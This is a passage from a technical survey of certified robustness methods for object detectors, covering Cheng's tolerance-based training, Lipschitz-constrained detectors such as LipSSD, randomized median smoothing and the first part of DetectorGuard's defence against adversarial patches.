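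When the loss for a cell is zero, both ends of every interval lie within tolerance, and so does everything between them, which amounts to a proof for that cell. A standard regression loss is zero only if the prediction matches the label exactly, which practically never happens, but a loss with a tolerance can reach zero. The paper's formal definition of distance has a small error: it gives a positive value even inside the permitted range, where the paper's code correctly returns zero.

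### Starting inside the network

Cheng limits changes to the features at an inner layer rather than to the input, as with the lane-detection network in the first section. The method starts three layers before the output and assumes each number entering these layers changes by at most ξ.

If the robust loss is zero in a cell, every scan whose features differ from the original ones by at most ξ gives that cell a probability on the correct side of the threshold and six other numbers within their tolerances. An engineer can check whether a particular altered scan stays within ξ by running the network up to the feature layer. But the engineer cannot tell in advance whether a few extra laser reflections from rain would push the features past ξ, because relating ξ to the scan would require bounds on all the earlier layers.

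### A box that contains the car

Cheng chose the tolerances to account for the vehicle's collision-avoidance system, which treats the detector's boxes as accurate and keeps a fixed distance from each one. This is dangerous if a detected car extends too far beyond its box.

A predicted box can have a high IoU and still leave part of the object outside it. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box that covers only the front 4.05 metres has an IoU of 0.9 but misses the last 45 centimetres. Containment requires the box to cover the whole car, but a box far larger than the car also satisfies it. The tolerances therefore limit how far the predicted size may differ from the true one.

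Cheng calculates how much to enlarge a predicted box so that it must contain the car. Let the predicted length be l and the predicted width w. If the logarithms are correct to within δ, the true length is at most l′ = 10^δ · l and the true width at most w′ = 10^δ · w. Let δ_x and δ_y be the tolerances for the two displacements, and φ the largest possible error in the heading. For small φ, it is enough to extend each end of the box by slightly more than

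√(δ_x² + δ_y²) + ½(l′ cos φ + w′ sin φ − l).

The first term allows for a misplaced centre, and the second for a car that is larger than predicted and slightly turned. Swapping length and width in the formula gives the extension on each side. If all tolerances are 0.01, the heading can be wrong by at most 0.8 degrees and the true car can be at most 2.3% larger than predicted. A predicted box of 4.5 × 1.8 metres then needs about 8 centimetres more at each end and 7 centimetres more on each side.

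NMS could undo this guarantee by deleting the enlarged box in favour of a higher-scoring neighbour. Cheng therefore replaces NMS with an algorithm called non-max-inclusion:

1. Discard all boxes with a probability below the threshold.
2. Take the remaining box with the highest probability and group it with all boxes that overlap it strongly.
3. Output one box that contains the whole group.
4. Repeat until no boxes remain.

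Every box above the threshold is inside some output box. A perturbation may change the ranking and the groups, but one of the output boxes still contains the enlarged box and therefore the car. The guarantee doesn't depend on the ranking, so this method doesn't need to determine which candidates could rank first, as IoUCert does.

The drawback is a larger final box. Cheng found that up to 20 predictions can belong to one car, and that the final box may be 60% wider and 30% longer than the original. The box for a 1.8-metre-wide car would then be 2.9 metres wide. Part of this increase occurs because the prototype repeatedly makes the top box 5% longer and 10% wider until it contains the others. Five rounds increase the length by 28% and the width by 61%, even if the group is spread out in only one direction. A box fitted tightly around the group would often be smaller.

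The method is also biased towards reporting too many cars rather than missing one. Cheng treats false detections as a matter of performance rather than safety, because the paper concerns self-driving vehicles. Cheng takes the opposite view for driver assistance systems, where the driver remains in control and can deal with a missed car, but a false alarm may trigger emergency braking and cause a rear-end collision.

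### Results of the hardening

The experiments use KITTI, a set of driving scenes recorded with cameras and lidar. Cheng set the feature change to 0.001, the probability threshold to 0.5 and the tolerance for the other outputs to 0.01. At these settings, the robust loss was already zero for some conventionally trained models, so the new training had nothing to improve in them. Cheng suggests increasing the feature change to make the network more robust, but does not report results for larger values or the share of cells certified. The paper presents a worked-out design but little evidence that the training succeeds when the robust loss is not already zero.

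The printed code also has an error in the final layer. A lower limit for the output must combine the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. The code does this for two layers, but applies the final layer once to all the lower limits and once to all the upper limits. Suppose the final layer computes 2p − q, with p between 1 and 1.2 and q between 1 and 1.4. The output can lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1.4, but the code gives 2 · 1 − 1 = 1 for the lower limit and 2 · 1.2 − 1.4 = 1 for the upper one. Cheng's theorem assumes sound bounds, so this error does not affect it, but a loss of zero from this code does not prove that the theorem applies.

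### From the pixels to the grid

Training with bounds computed from the pixels onward is more ambitious. According to Lébé and colleagues, Nirala and Sarkar's *Towards Certified Object Detectors* (2025) uses IBP to train and certify a runway detector based on a modified YOLOv2. The detector works on 128 × 128 pixel crops from LARD, and the certification covers pixelwise changes, which the IoUCert experiments left out. Lébé and colleagues count this method among those that do not yet apply to large detectors and datasets.

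Their own detector, LipSSD, avoids intervals altogether by limiting how fast the output of each constrained layer can change. A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where the bars denote Euclidean length. For a linear layer, the smallest possible L is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. If one layer has the constant L₁ and the next has L₂, the two together have a constant of at most L₁ · L₂. A network in which every layer has a constant of 1 therefore cannot increase the distance between two images, however deep it is.

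Lébé and colleagues keep all the stretch factors of each convolution close to 1, because limiting only the largest would let a layer shrink most signals, and the training gradients would fade. They also replace the ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of numbers and so keeps all their values. For pooling, they mostly take the Euclidean length of the numbers in each window. They keep one standard max-pooling layer with overlapping windows, where a single input can affect nine outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant can be as high as √9 = 3.

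Training takes about twice as long as for a standard SSD. Afterwards, the detector stores its weights in ordinary convolutional layers and runs no slower than a standard SSD. Unlike IBP training, the constraint doesn't depend on a chosen ε, and it holds for every image, not just the training images.

### What the limit proves about one cell

Suppose the class scores of one candidate box are L-Lipschitz as a group. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε then changes the list of scores by a vector of length at most Lε. The margin of class c over class k changes most if this vector lowers score c and raises score k by the same amount. Each score then changes by Lε/√2, so the margin falls by √2 · Lε. The box keeps its class for every perturbation with

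ε < margin / (√2 · L),

where the margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores on the original image. SSD treats "background" as one of its classes, so this also shows that the box does not turn into background. A certificate for a detection would additionally have to show that the class probability stays above the detector's score threshold.

With a margin of 1.2 and L = 1, the box keeps its class up to a distance of 0.85. If the path to the scores includes the overlapping pooling layer, L is 3 and the distance falls to 0.28. For the 300 × 300 pixel images that Lébé and colleagues use in their main test, a distance of 0.85 amounts to about 0.4 grey levels if the change is spread evenly over all the pixels. The calculation needs only one run of the network, without bound propagation or splitting.

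The box's location has no such protection. Lébé and colleagues left the box head, the layers that compute the offsets, unconstrained because how well Lipschitz networks can predict numerical quantities is still an open question. If an offset is a weighted sum of the features and its weight vector has length 50, a feature change of length 0.1 can move the offset by 5. A box could therefore keep its certified class, "runway", while its edges move far from the runway.

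After training, one could measure the length of these weights and derive a limit for each offset, which IoUCert could turn into a bound on the IoU. But the training doesn't keep the weights small, so the limit may be too wide to be useful. A better approach might be to combine the constrained backbone with Cheng's tolerance loss. If the backbone has Lipschitz constant L, an image change of length ε moves each feature by at most Lε, so a guarantee for feature changes up to ξ would extend to all image changes up to ξ/L. With Cheng's ξ of 0.001 and L = 1, however, the largest change covered would be equivalent to changing one colour channel of a single pixel by a quarter of a grey level.

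Lébé and colleagues regard Lipschitz constraints as a promising direction for certifying detectors, but they test their own models only with attacks.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The table shows mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, in percent. SLipSSD is a variant that rescales the layers, which increases the Lipschitz constant and allows more accurate predictions. The class and location attacks increase the detector's classification and localisation errors, and the vanishing attack is meant to make the detector miss objects. The attacks may change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3 for Pascal VOC and up to 1 for KITTI and LARD.

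| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Class attack | Location attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pascal VOC | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| Pascal VOC | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
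| LARD | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| LARD | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

The Lipschitz constraint lowers LipSSD's clean accuracy by 22 points on Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes, by 3 points on KITTI, which has three, and by 0.3 points on LARD, which has one. Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on datasets like Pascal VOC. The constraint also prevents them from starting with weights pretrained on a larger image collection, and they say this may reduce clean accuracy. Some of the 22-point drop may therefore come from the lack of pretraining rather than directly from the constraint.

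LipSSD withstands the location attack much better than the standard SSD, even though its box head is unconstrained. The box and classification heads use the same features, and steadier features apparently make the boxes steadier too. This is only an observation about particular attacks, so a different perturbation might still move the boxes.

On LARD, the location attack reduces LipSSD's accuracy from 94.8% to 20.3%, so no sound certificate for this model could guarantee more than 20.3% accuracy at that perturbation size on the same images. FCOS, an anchor-free detector, does better with the same kind of constraint. The constraint raises its accuracy on LARD from 2.2% to 37.4% under the location attack and from 16.0% to 67.1% under the class attack, but lowers its clean accuracy from 96.5% to 88.8%.

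Small objects limit the size of the changes a detector can be certified against, however it is trained. Suppose a runway covers 10 × 10 pixels and differs from the surrounding ground by 0.1 in each of the three colour channels. Painting over it to match the ground changes the image by a Euclidean distance of √300 · 0.1 = 1.73. The image halfway between the two versions is 0.87 from each, and the detector can give only one answer for it. The detector therefore can't be certified both to find the runway in the original and to report nothing in the painted version under all changes up to a distance of 1, the size of the attacks on LARD. Larger or more distinct runways can be certified against larger changes.

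In SLipSSD, a single temperature setting, T, controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Lébé and colleagues multiply the class scores by T before computing the classification loss, then divide the loss by T. With two classes, a margin of 0.5 and T = 1, the loss is 0.47, and training continues to increase the margin. With T = 20, the loss is practically zero, so training can concentrate on images that the detector still gets wrong. Raising T therefore makes detectors more accurate but reduces their margins. An unconstrained network could bypass the effect of T by multiplying all its scores by a large number, but the Lipschitz limit prevents this.

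The constraint can also be combined with adversarial training. On Pascal VOC, with attacks of up to 5, an adversarially trained SSD has a clean accuracy of 64.1%, and an adversarially trained SLipSSD has 61.2%. Against an attack that changes class labels and was not used in training, the standard SSD has 38.4% accuracy and SLipSSD has 53.7%. SLipSSD does slightly worse against the two attacks used in training.

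### Certificates for every pixel

Researchers have already used Lipschitz limits to certify semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. Such a network outputs class scores for each pixel, and the pixel's position is fixed, so there are no offsets to bound and no boxes to suppress. The resulting map shows where each class appears but does not separate two cars that overlap in the image.

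Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, apply the margin formula to each pixel. Dividing the pixel's margin by √2 · L gives a radius, the distance up to which its class cannot change. They then use the fact that one perturbation has to pay for all the changes. If the scores of all pixels together are L-Lipschitz, a perturbation of length ε can change a set of pixels only if

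r₁² + r₂² + … ≤ ε²,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the radii of these pixels. To find the largest number of pixels that an attacker could change, they sort the pixels by radius and add up the squares, starting with the smallest, until they exceed ε².

Suppose an image has 10,000 correctly classified pixels, each with a radius of 0.02, and the perturbation may have a length of up to 0.1. No pixel can be certified individually. But changing one pixel's classification uses at least 0.0004 of the allowed squared length of 0.01, so the attacker can change at most 25 classifications. At least 9,975 pixels remain correctly classified, although we can't tell from the certificate which ones.

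The same calculation could help with the detector property that allows the good box to vary from image to image. If 12 candidate boxes predict "runway", each with a radius of 0.3, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least √12 · 0.3 = 1.04 to change the class of all of them, which is more than three times the radius of each box alone. At least one box keeps the right class under any smaller perturbation. This would require a Lipschitz limit that covers the scores of all 12 boxes together, and it still would not guarantee the boxes' positions.

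Massena and colleagues call their bound pessimistic because it assumes an attacker can distribute the change freely among the scores. But neighbouring pixels depend on many of the same features, so some combinations of changes may be impossible.

On 1024 × 1024 pixel street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, their network has a certified pixel accuracy of 81.80% for perturbations of length 0.1 and 77.34% for length 0.17. Certification takes about a tenth of a second per image. A perturbation of length 0.1 can change every colour value in an image of this size by about a seventieth of a grey level, or a single colour value by 25 grey levels.

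A guarantee that 80% of the pixels stay correct would still allow an attacker to erase a pedestrian, who may cover less than 1% of a street scene. Massena and colleagues therefore also compute the certificate over the object's pixels alone. On endoscopy images of polyps, they could guarantee only that the network misses at most 61% of the polyp pixels for perturbations of length 0.1, and at most 87% for length 0.3. These figures come from a different network and dataset, but they show how much weaker a guarantee can be when it concerns the object rather than the whole image.

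The main alternative is SegCertify, a randomized smoothing method for segmentation from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021). It runs an unconstrained network on many noisy copies of the image and may decline to classify some pixels, which Massena and colleagues count as errors. On the street scenes, with 80 copies per image, SegCertify certified 83.13% of pixels for perturbations of length 0.1. This was slightly more than the Lipschitz network certified, but it took about 600 times as long.

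This advantage may come from the more accurate unconstrained network rather than from better bounds. To separate the two, Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network on photographs of pets. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound did.

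## Smoothing a detector with random noise: certified boxes from medians

SegCertify needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. Chiang and colleagues had applied randomized smoothing to object detectors in the same way a year earlier. They treat the whole detector, including the score threshold and NMS, as a black box that turns an image into a list of boxes. Their method makes 2,000 copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each, runs the detector on all of them and reports the median of the results. A theorem bounds how far an attacker can move that median.

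### Why averaging gives weak bounds

Randomized smoothing started with classifiers, where the noisy copies vote on the class. Suppose the answer to some yes-or-no question, such as "is this a dog?", is "yes" with probability p when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If an attacker changes the image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the probability of "yes" is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

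where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The most fragile question depends only on where the noisy image lies along the direction of the attack. Along that line the noise has a standard deviation of σ, so the attack shifts the distribution by ε/σ standard deviations. Chiang and colleagues use σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, a ratio of 1.44. A class that wins 99% of the noisy copies then keeps at least 81% of them under any permitted attack.

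For a box edge, the natural counterpart of the vote is the average position over all noisy copies. The same result applies if the position has known limits. If the average lies a fraction m of the way from the lower limit to the upper one, then after an attack the fraction lies between Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε/σ).

In an image 416 pixels wide, an edge with an average position of 208 has m = 0.5. The bounds are then 31 and 385, which barely narrow down its position. They would be the same even if every noisy copy put the edge within a pixel of 208, because the formula uses only the average and the limits. The bounds also depend on where the object is. An edge with an average position of 40 could move anywhere between 1 and 231, a range about a third narrower than for the edge at 208.

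If the output has no known limits, this formula gives no bound. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), which smooths forecasts of where people will walk, therefore offers the average only for functions with known limits and uses the median for the rest.

### The percentile theorem

The median of the noisy outputs is the value with half of them on either side. Chiang and colleagues prove that, for every attack of Euclidean size below ε, the median on the attacked image lies between two percentiles of the noisy outputs on the original image:

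lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ)

upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ).

With a ratio of 1.44, these are the 7.5th and the 92.5th percentiles.

Let u be the 92.5th percentile of the noisy edge positions on the original image. The proof reduces the edge position to whether it is at or below u. The probability that it is at or below u is 0.925 on the original image and at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.925) − 1.44) = Φ(0) = 0.5 on an attacked image. The median of the noisy positions on the attacked image is therefore also at or below u. The same argument from the other side gives the lower bound.

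The bound now gets tighter as the noisy outputs get closer together. If the edge positions are normally distributed around 208 with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the median stays within 1.44 × 3 = 4.3 pixels of 208. Outliers have little effect on the bound. If the detector puts the edge 200 pixels away on 1% of the copies, the average moves by 2 pixels, but the median and the two percentiles barely change.

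More noise brings the percentiles closer together. Doubling σ to 0.5 would replace the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles with the 24th and 76th, but the detector would have to find objects in noisier images. Even σ = 0.25 is a lot of noise, with a standard deviation of about 64 grey levels per pixel value. In a 416 × 416 pixel colour image, the noise typically has a Euclidean length of about 180, 500 times the length of the attack.

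### Bounds from 2,000 samples

Nobody can compute the exact percentiles of a detector's noisy outputs, so Chiang and colleagues estimate them by sorting the 2,000 results. The 92.5th percentile should lie near the 1,850th value, but it could be higher by chance. They therefore take the upper bound from around the 1,900th value, chosen with a binomial calculation to be at or above the true percentile with 99.999% confidence. The lower bound comes from around the 100th value. In the example above, this widens the margin from 4.3 pixels to about 5.

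The number of samples also limits the size of the attacks that the method can cover. With 2,000 samples, the highest percentile that the largest value exceeds with 99.999% confidence is about the 99.4th, which corresponds to ε = 0.63. With 100 samples, the limit would be 0.31 even if every copy gave the same box, which is less than the 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues certify.

### Turning a list of boxes into fixed coordinates

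The theorem applies to one number at a time, but a detector returns a list whose length and order vary from copy to copy. Chiang and colleagues convert the list into a fixed row of slots. Each slot holds five numbers: the four edges of a box and its class label. They fill empty slots at the end with infinity.

The order matters a great deal. Suppose a photograph contains a dog at the top, a car in the middle and a bicycle at the bottom, and the slots follow this order. The detector finds the car and the bicycle on every noisy copy but misses the dog on 40% of them. Whenever the dog is missing, the car moves up into slot 1 and the bicycle into slot 2:

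| Slot | On 60% of copies | On 40% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | car |
| 2 | car | bicycle |
| 3 | bicycle | empty |

In both slot 1 and slot 2, the lower and upper percentiles now belong to different objects, and slot 3 may be empty. The method cannot certify any of the three boxes, although the detector found the car and the bicycle every time.

Binning limits this damage by giving each group of boxes its own row of slots. With one bin per class, a missing dog box affects only the dog bin. Chiang and colleagues also try binning by location, dividing the image into 3 × 3 regions and assigning each box by its centre. A box near a border can still switch bins between noisy copies of the image.

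The boxes within a bin need a consistent order. Sorting by confidence score is fragile, because noise can easily reverse the order of two cars with scores of 0.91 and 0.90. Sorting by position, top to bottom and then left to right, usually works better.

The method takes the median of each coordinate separately, so the result may be a box that the detector never predicted. If a slot holds three different boxes equally often, with left edges at 10, 100 and 200 and right edges at 250, 150 and 300, the medians are 100 and 250, which come from two different boxes. When one box fills a slot on more than half of the copies, all four medians stay within the range of that box's noisy positions.

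### From coordinate bounds to certified boxes

Each slot now has a lower and an upper limit for every edge. Chiang and colleagues find the lowest IoU by checking the 16 vertices, as VerifIoU later did with deterministic bounds. Suppose a car's true box is 96 × 64 pixels and the median edges match it exactly, with a margin of 5 pixels each way. The worst case is a box 5 pixels too small on every side, with an IoU of 86 × 54 / 6,144 = 0.76. For an object of 20 × 20 pixels, the same margin gives an IoU of 0.25, so the certificate fails at the usual threshold of 0.5.

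The class label must have equal lower and upper limits. Together with the infinite padding, the sampling correction leads to a simple rule of thumb:

- A box that fills its slot on at least half of the copies appears in the smoothed detector's output.
- A box needs to fill its slot on more than about 95% of the copies before the method can certify it.
- A slot that contains a box on 10% of the copies is empty in the output, but an attack might fill it.

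Chiang and colleagues summarise the results with two rates. Certified recall is the number of certified boxes divided by the number of true objects. Certified precision is the number of certified boxes divided by the largest number of boxes the detector might report under attack. Unlike IoUCert, the method therefore accounts for false detections.

### What the low recalls mean

The base detector is a YOLOv3 network trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with many objects per image. Chiang and colleagues did not retrain it. Without an attack, the smoothed detector has a precision of 89.3% and a recall of 16.1% on 500 images at a confidence threshold of 0.8. The guarantees weaken as the permitted attack grows.

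| Attack size ε | Percentiles used | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34.5 and 65.5 | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 15.9 and 84.1 | 41.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.36 | 7.5 and 92.5 | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 and 97.7 | 15.8% | 6.8% |

At ε = 0.36, nine out of 100 objects have a certificate. Most of the shortfall comes from smoothing and the high threshold, since the smoothed detector finds only 16 of the 100 objects even without an attack. It still finds more than half of those under every permitted attack. Certified precision falls faster than recall because a stronger attack could fill many more slots. A certified precision of 28.9% means the detector might report up to 3.5 boxes for every certified one.

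On the full set of 5,000 images, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the smoothed detector's recall from 20.9% to 37.9%. But certified recall rises only from 11.4% to 14.7%, and certified precision falls from 29.7% to 10.1%.

Average precision combines the rates at different thresholds into one score. The original YOLOv3 scores 48.7% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The next table shows how much smoothing lowers the score and how much the result depends on the conversion into slots. Every row uses boxes sorted by location.

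| Bins | Denoiser | Average precision, no attack | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| By class | yes | 29.8% | 3.3% |
| By location | yes | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| By class and location | yes | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| By class and location | no | 9.5% | 0.4% |

The denoiser is a separate network that removes most of the noise before the image reaches the detector. The proof still holds with the denoiser added, because the theorem applies to any function of the noisy image, including a denoiser followed by a detector. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) later applied both median smoothing and the denoised version to image-quality scores.

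The black-box approach also applies to two-stage detectors, which propose regions before they classify them. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN both score higher than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but their certified average precision is only 1.5% and 1.7%, respectively.

Chiang and colleagues also attacked their best smoothed detector and reduced its recall by only 1.1%. They conclude that the certificate is probably quite loose. However, the attack used only 20 steps and five noisy copies to estimate each gradient, so a stronger one might find more failures. The detector's true robustness lies somewhere in the wide range between the certified figures and the attack results.

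### A guarantee for the smoothed detector only

The certificate covers the median over noisy copies, not the original YOLOv3, which can still fail on an attacked image where the smoothed detector is certified. Suppose the original network draws the right box everywhere except on a tiny set of images around one adversarial example. Noisy copies almost never land in that set, so the median is correct and the certificate is valid, but the original network still fails on the adversarial example. PAC verification's statistical results, by contrast, apply to the unchanged network.

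Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to run the smoothed detector in operation. At 2,000 passes per image, a network that processes 50 images a second would need 40 seconds for each image. Lébé and colleagues identify this delay as the obstacle for systems that need fast detections. Six years after the method appeared, it is still the smoothing approach they discuss for detectors, and they describe certified defences for detection as at an early stage.

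A deployed system that only needs the median may need fewer passes, because it doesn't have to estimate the outer percentiles. But the theorem bounds the exact median, while the system reports the median of a sample. With 2,000 samples, the reported value almost always lies between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the noisy outputs on the attacked image. With 100 samples, this range widens to roughly the 37th to 63rd. A guarantee for the reported value would have to allow for this sampling error.

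According to *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026), two recent smoothing methods for regression, α-smoothing and RS-Reg, guarantee that the smoothed output stays close to the original model's output, although the system uses the smoothed prediction. Zhang and Frank centre their certificates on the smoothed prediction instead. The percentile theorem also bounds the smoothed output directly, so its limits on each edge are available in operation, when the true box is unknown, but certified precision and recall require labelled images.

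### Better bounds for the average

Zhang and Frank return to the average and repair much of its weakness by measuring how widely the noisy outputs spread. If their standard deviation is s, an attack of size ε can move the average by at most

s · √(e^(ε²/σ²) − 1).

For the ratio of 1.44, this bound is 2.64s. An edge with a standard deviation of 3 pixels can move by at most 7.9 pixels, whereas under the older bound it could move across almost the whole image.

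They tighten the bound further with the gradient of the smoothed output, which measures how fast the average changes as the image changes. If G is the length of this gradient, the limit becomes

√(s² − σ²G²) · √(e^(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²) + εG.

When the output depends linearly on the image, s equals σG, so the first term vanishes and the limit is 1.44s, or 4.3 pixels in the example. The median gives the same limit for this edge. When the gradient is zero, the limit is 2.21s.

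Zhang and Frank tested their bounds on a network that estimates the angle of rotated handwritten digits. Using the gradient made the certificates significantly tighter than those of α-smoothing. They did not test detectors, whose outputs are harder to bound this way. If a box jumps 200 pixels on 1% of the copies because another box takes its slot, the standard deviation is at least 20 pixels, and the bound without the gradient allows the average to move by 52 pixels. Such rare jumps have little effect on the percentiles, so the median still looks better suited to boxes.

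### Certifying the whole box at once

Bounding each edge separately allows combinations of edges that never occur together, a weakness shared by the corner intervals in VerifIoU. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) avoids this by treating each output as a single point and measuring distances between outputs. For boxes, a suitable distance is one minus the IoU. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, where a ball is the set of all outputs within a given distance of its centre.

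Let R be the radius of a ball around this centre that still contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any permitted attack. The smoothed output on the attacked image is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of those outputs, so this second ball has a radius of at most R. The two balls therefore share at least one output. That output is within R of both centres, so the centres are at most 2R apart.

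When ε/σ is 1.44, the formula for yes-or-no questions shows that it is enough for the ball to contain slightly more than 92.5% of the noisy outputs on the original image. Finding the smallest ball exactly can take too long, so Kumar and Goldstein use the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the limit on how far the smoothed output can move from 2R to 3R. If the required share of noisy boxes has an IoU of at least 0.9 with the centre, R is 0.1 and the smoothed box keeps an IoU of at least 0.7 with its original position. If the boxes only reach an IoU of 0.8 with the centre, the guaranteed IoU drops to 0.4.

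The loss from the factor of three can therefore be larger than the loss from the edge-by-edge method. The procedure also needs far more computation, with 10,000 noisy copies to find the centre and a million to certify it.

### Camera and lidar together

Even a small rotation of a car can change many pixels and lidar points by large amounts, so a limit on Euclidean distance does not suit a turning car. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend median smoothing to changes in a vehicle's rotation or distance, for detectors that combine a camera with lidar. They consider one vehicle ahead, which either turns by up to 30 degrees each way or stands anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away.

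They cut the range of angles into 600 pieces of 0.1 degrees and use a driving simulator to produce the image and the lidar points at the end of each piece. Any angle in between gives an input close to one of these, and the percentile theorem covers the remaining gap. The camera and lidar inputs receive noise with separate standard deviations, σ_x and σ_p. If the gap is at most M_x for the image and M_p for the lidar points, the ratio ε/σ becomes

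√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²).

With gaps of 0.1 and 0.075 and a standard deviation of 0.25 for both sensors, the ratio is 0.5. The detector's median confidence at every angle is then at least the lowest 31st-percentile confidence among the simulated angles.

The proof assumes that no two inputs within a small piece differ by more than the two at its ends. The certificates depend on this assumption, which Huang and colleagues checked by sampling but did not prove.

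The experiments test four detectors, retrained on noisy data, on 62 scenes for each kind of change. The table shows the percentage of scenes with a certificate. "Found" means a confidence above 0.8 throughout the range, and "overlap" means a volume IoU above 0.5 with the true three-dimensional box.

| Detector | Sensors | 10° turn: found | 10° turn: overlap | 30° turn: found | 30° turn: overlap | 10–15 m: found | 10–15 m: overlap |
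|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8 | 0 | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| SECOND | lidar | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | both | 88.7 | 100 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | both | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are far higher than those for COCO, but the task is much easier, with a single vehicle, small images and a one-parameter perturbation. Huang and colleagues highlight certified rates of 100% for detection and 53.23% for overlap under rotation, but the first is for FocalsConv and the second is for CLOCs. For turns of up to 30 degrees, no detector can have both certificates on more than half of the scenes.

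Using two sensors helps in CLOCs but isn't enough by itself, since FocalsConv also uses two and has no overlap certificate in any of these columns. This is partly because the certificate is conservative. When Huang and colleagues tested the smoothed FocalsConv at intervals of 0.01 degrees, its overlap stayed above 0.5 on every scene for turns of up to 10 degrees, yet they could certify none. For CLOCs and turns of up to 30 degrees, the rate was 98.4% in the test but only 53.2% could be certified. The certified detection rates, by contrast, often match the test results. The overlap bound is more conservative because it combines the smallest possible shared volume with the largest possible total volume, like VerifIoU's naive bound, and must also allow for an uncertain heading.

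Certification takes 600,000 runs per scene for the full range of angles, though this happens before deployment. COMMIT also avoids sorting and binning because it follows only the vehicle box with the highest confidence. Huang and colleagues say it is straightforward to extend COMMIT to several objects using the box alignment that Chiang and colleagues introduced. On COCO, however, the choice of bins alone changed the certified average precision from 1.2% to 4.2%, so alignment could remove much of what COMMIT certifies for a single vehicle.

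## Guarantees against patches that hide objects: DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker

The smoothed detectors of the previous section tolerate small changes spread over the whole image, but not a patch whose pixels the attacker can set to any value. Turning a black 32 × 32 pixel square white changes an image by a Euclidean distance of 55, about 150 times the 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues certify.

In a hiding attack, the patch makes the detector miss an object. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first certificates against such attacks. It assumes a single patch of known size and distinguishes three categories of patch position: over the object, close to it and far from it. The attacker knows the whole defence and chooses the worst position within the category.

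### A map that a patch can only dent

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, alongside a second network that produces a coarse map of where objects are. The second network is a patch-robust image classifier that processes one part of the image at a time.

In ResNet-50, a common backbone, each feature depends on a region of 483 × 483 pixels, which is larger than a 416 × 416 image, so one patch can affect every feature. DetectorGuard's map uses BagNet, a network whose features each depend on only 33 × 33 pixels and are spaced 8 pixels apart. A patch p pixels wide can then affect at most (p + 33 − 1)/8 features in each direction, rounded up. A 32-pixel patch can therefore affect at most 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the map's 48 × 48 = 2,304 features.

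Each feature yields a score for every class, and DetectorGuard replaces negative scores with zero, so a patch can erase evidence for an object but cannot add evidence against it. DetectorGuard then slides a window of 8 × 8 features across the map and sums each class's scores inside it. Each cell receives the average of these sums over the 64 windows that contain it, and the cell counts as occupied if the average for any object class exceeds a threshold, which is 32 for Pascal VOC.

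Suppose a large dog fills part of the image and every feature there has a "dog" score of 1. Each window on the dog has a score of 64. If a patch erases a block of 8 × 8 features, the windows around the block's central cells lose 36 of their 64 points on average. That leaves 28, so these cells become empty. At the block's corners the average loss is only about 20 points, and the cells stay occupied. The patch therefore makes a hole of only 4 × 4 cells in the map, although it controls all 64 features in the block.

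DetectorGuard next compares the map with the ordinary detector's boxes. It clears the occupied cells inside each box, because the detector has already accounted for them. If a dense cluster of occupied cells remains, DetectorGuard raises an alert and outputs no boxes. Otherwise it outputs the ordinary detector's boxes unchanged, including any that lie on empty parts of the map. Missing an object on the map therefore doesn't change the output on a clean image, but DetectorGuard cannot certify that object.

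### Detected, or an alert

To certify an object in a labelled image, Xiang and Mittal proceed in three steps:

1. Check that the detector finds the object in the clean image.
2. For every permitted patch position, set all the class scores that the patch can reach to zero and recompute the map.
3. Certify the object if a dense cluster of occupied cells remains inside its true box for every position.

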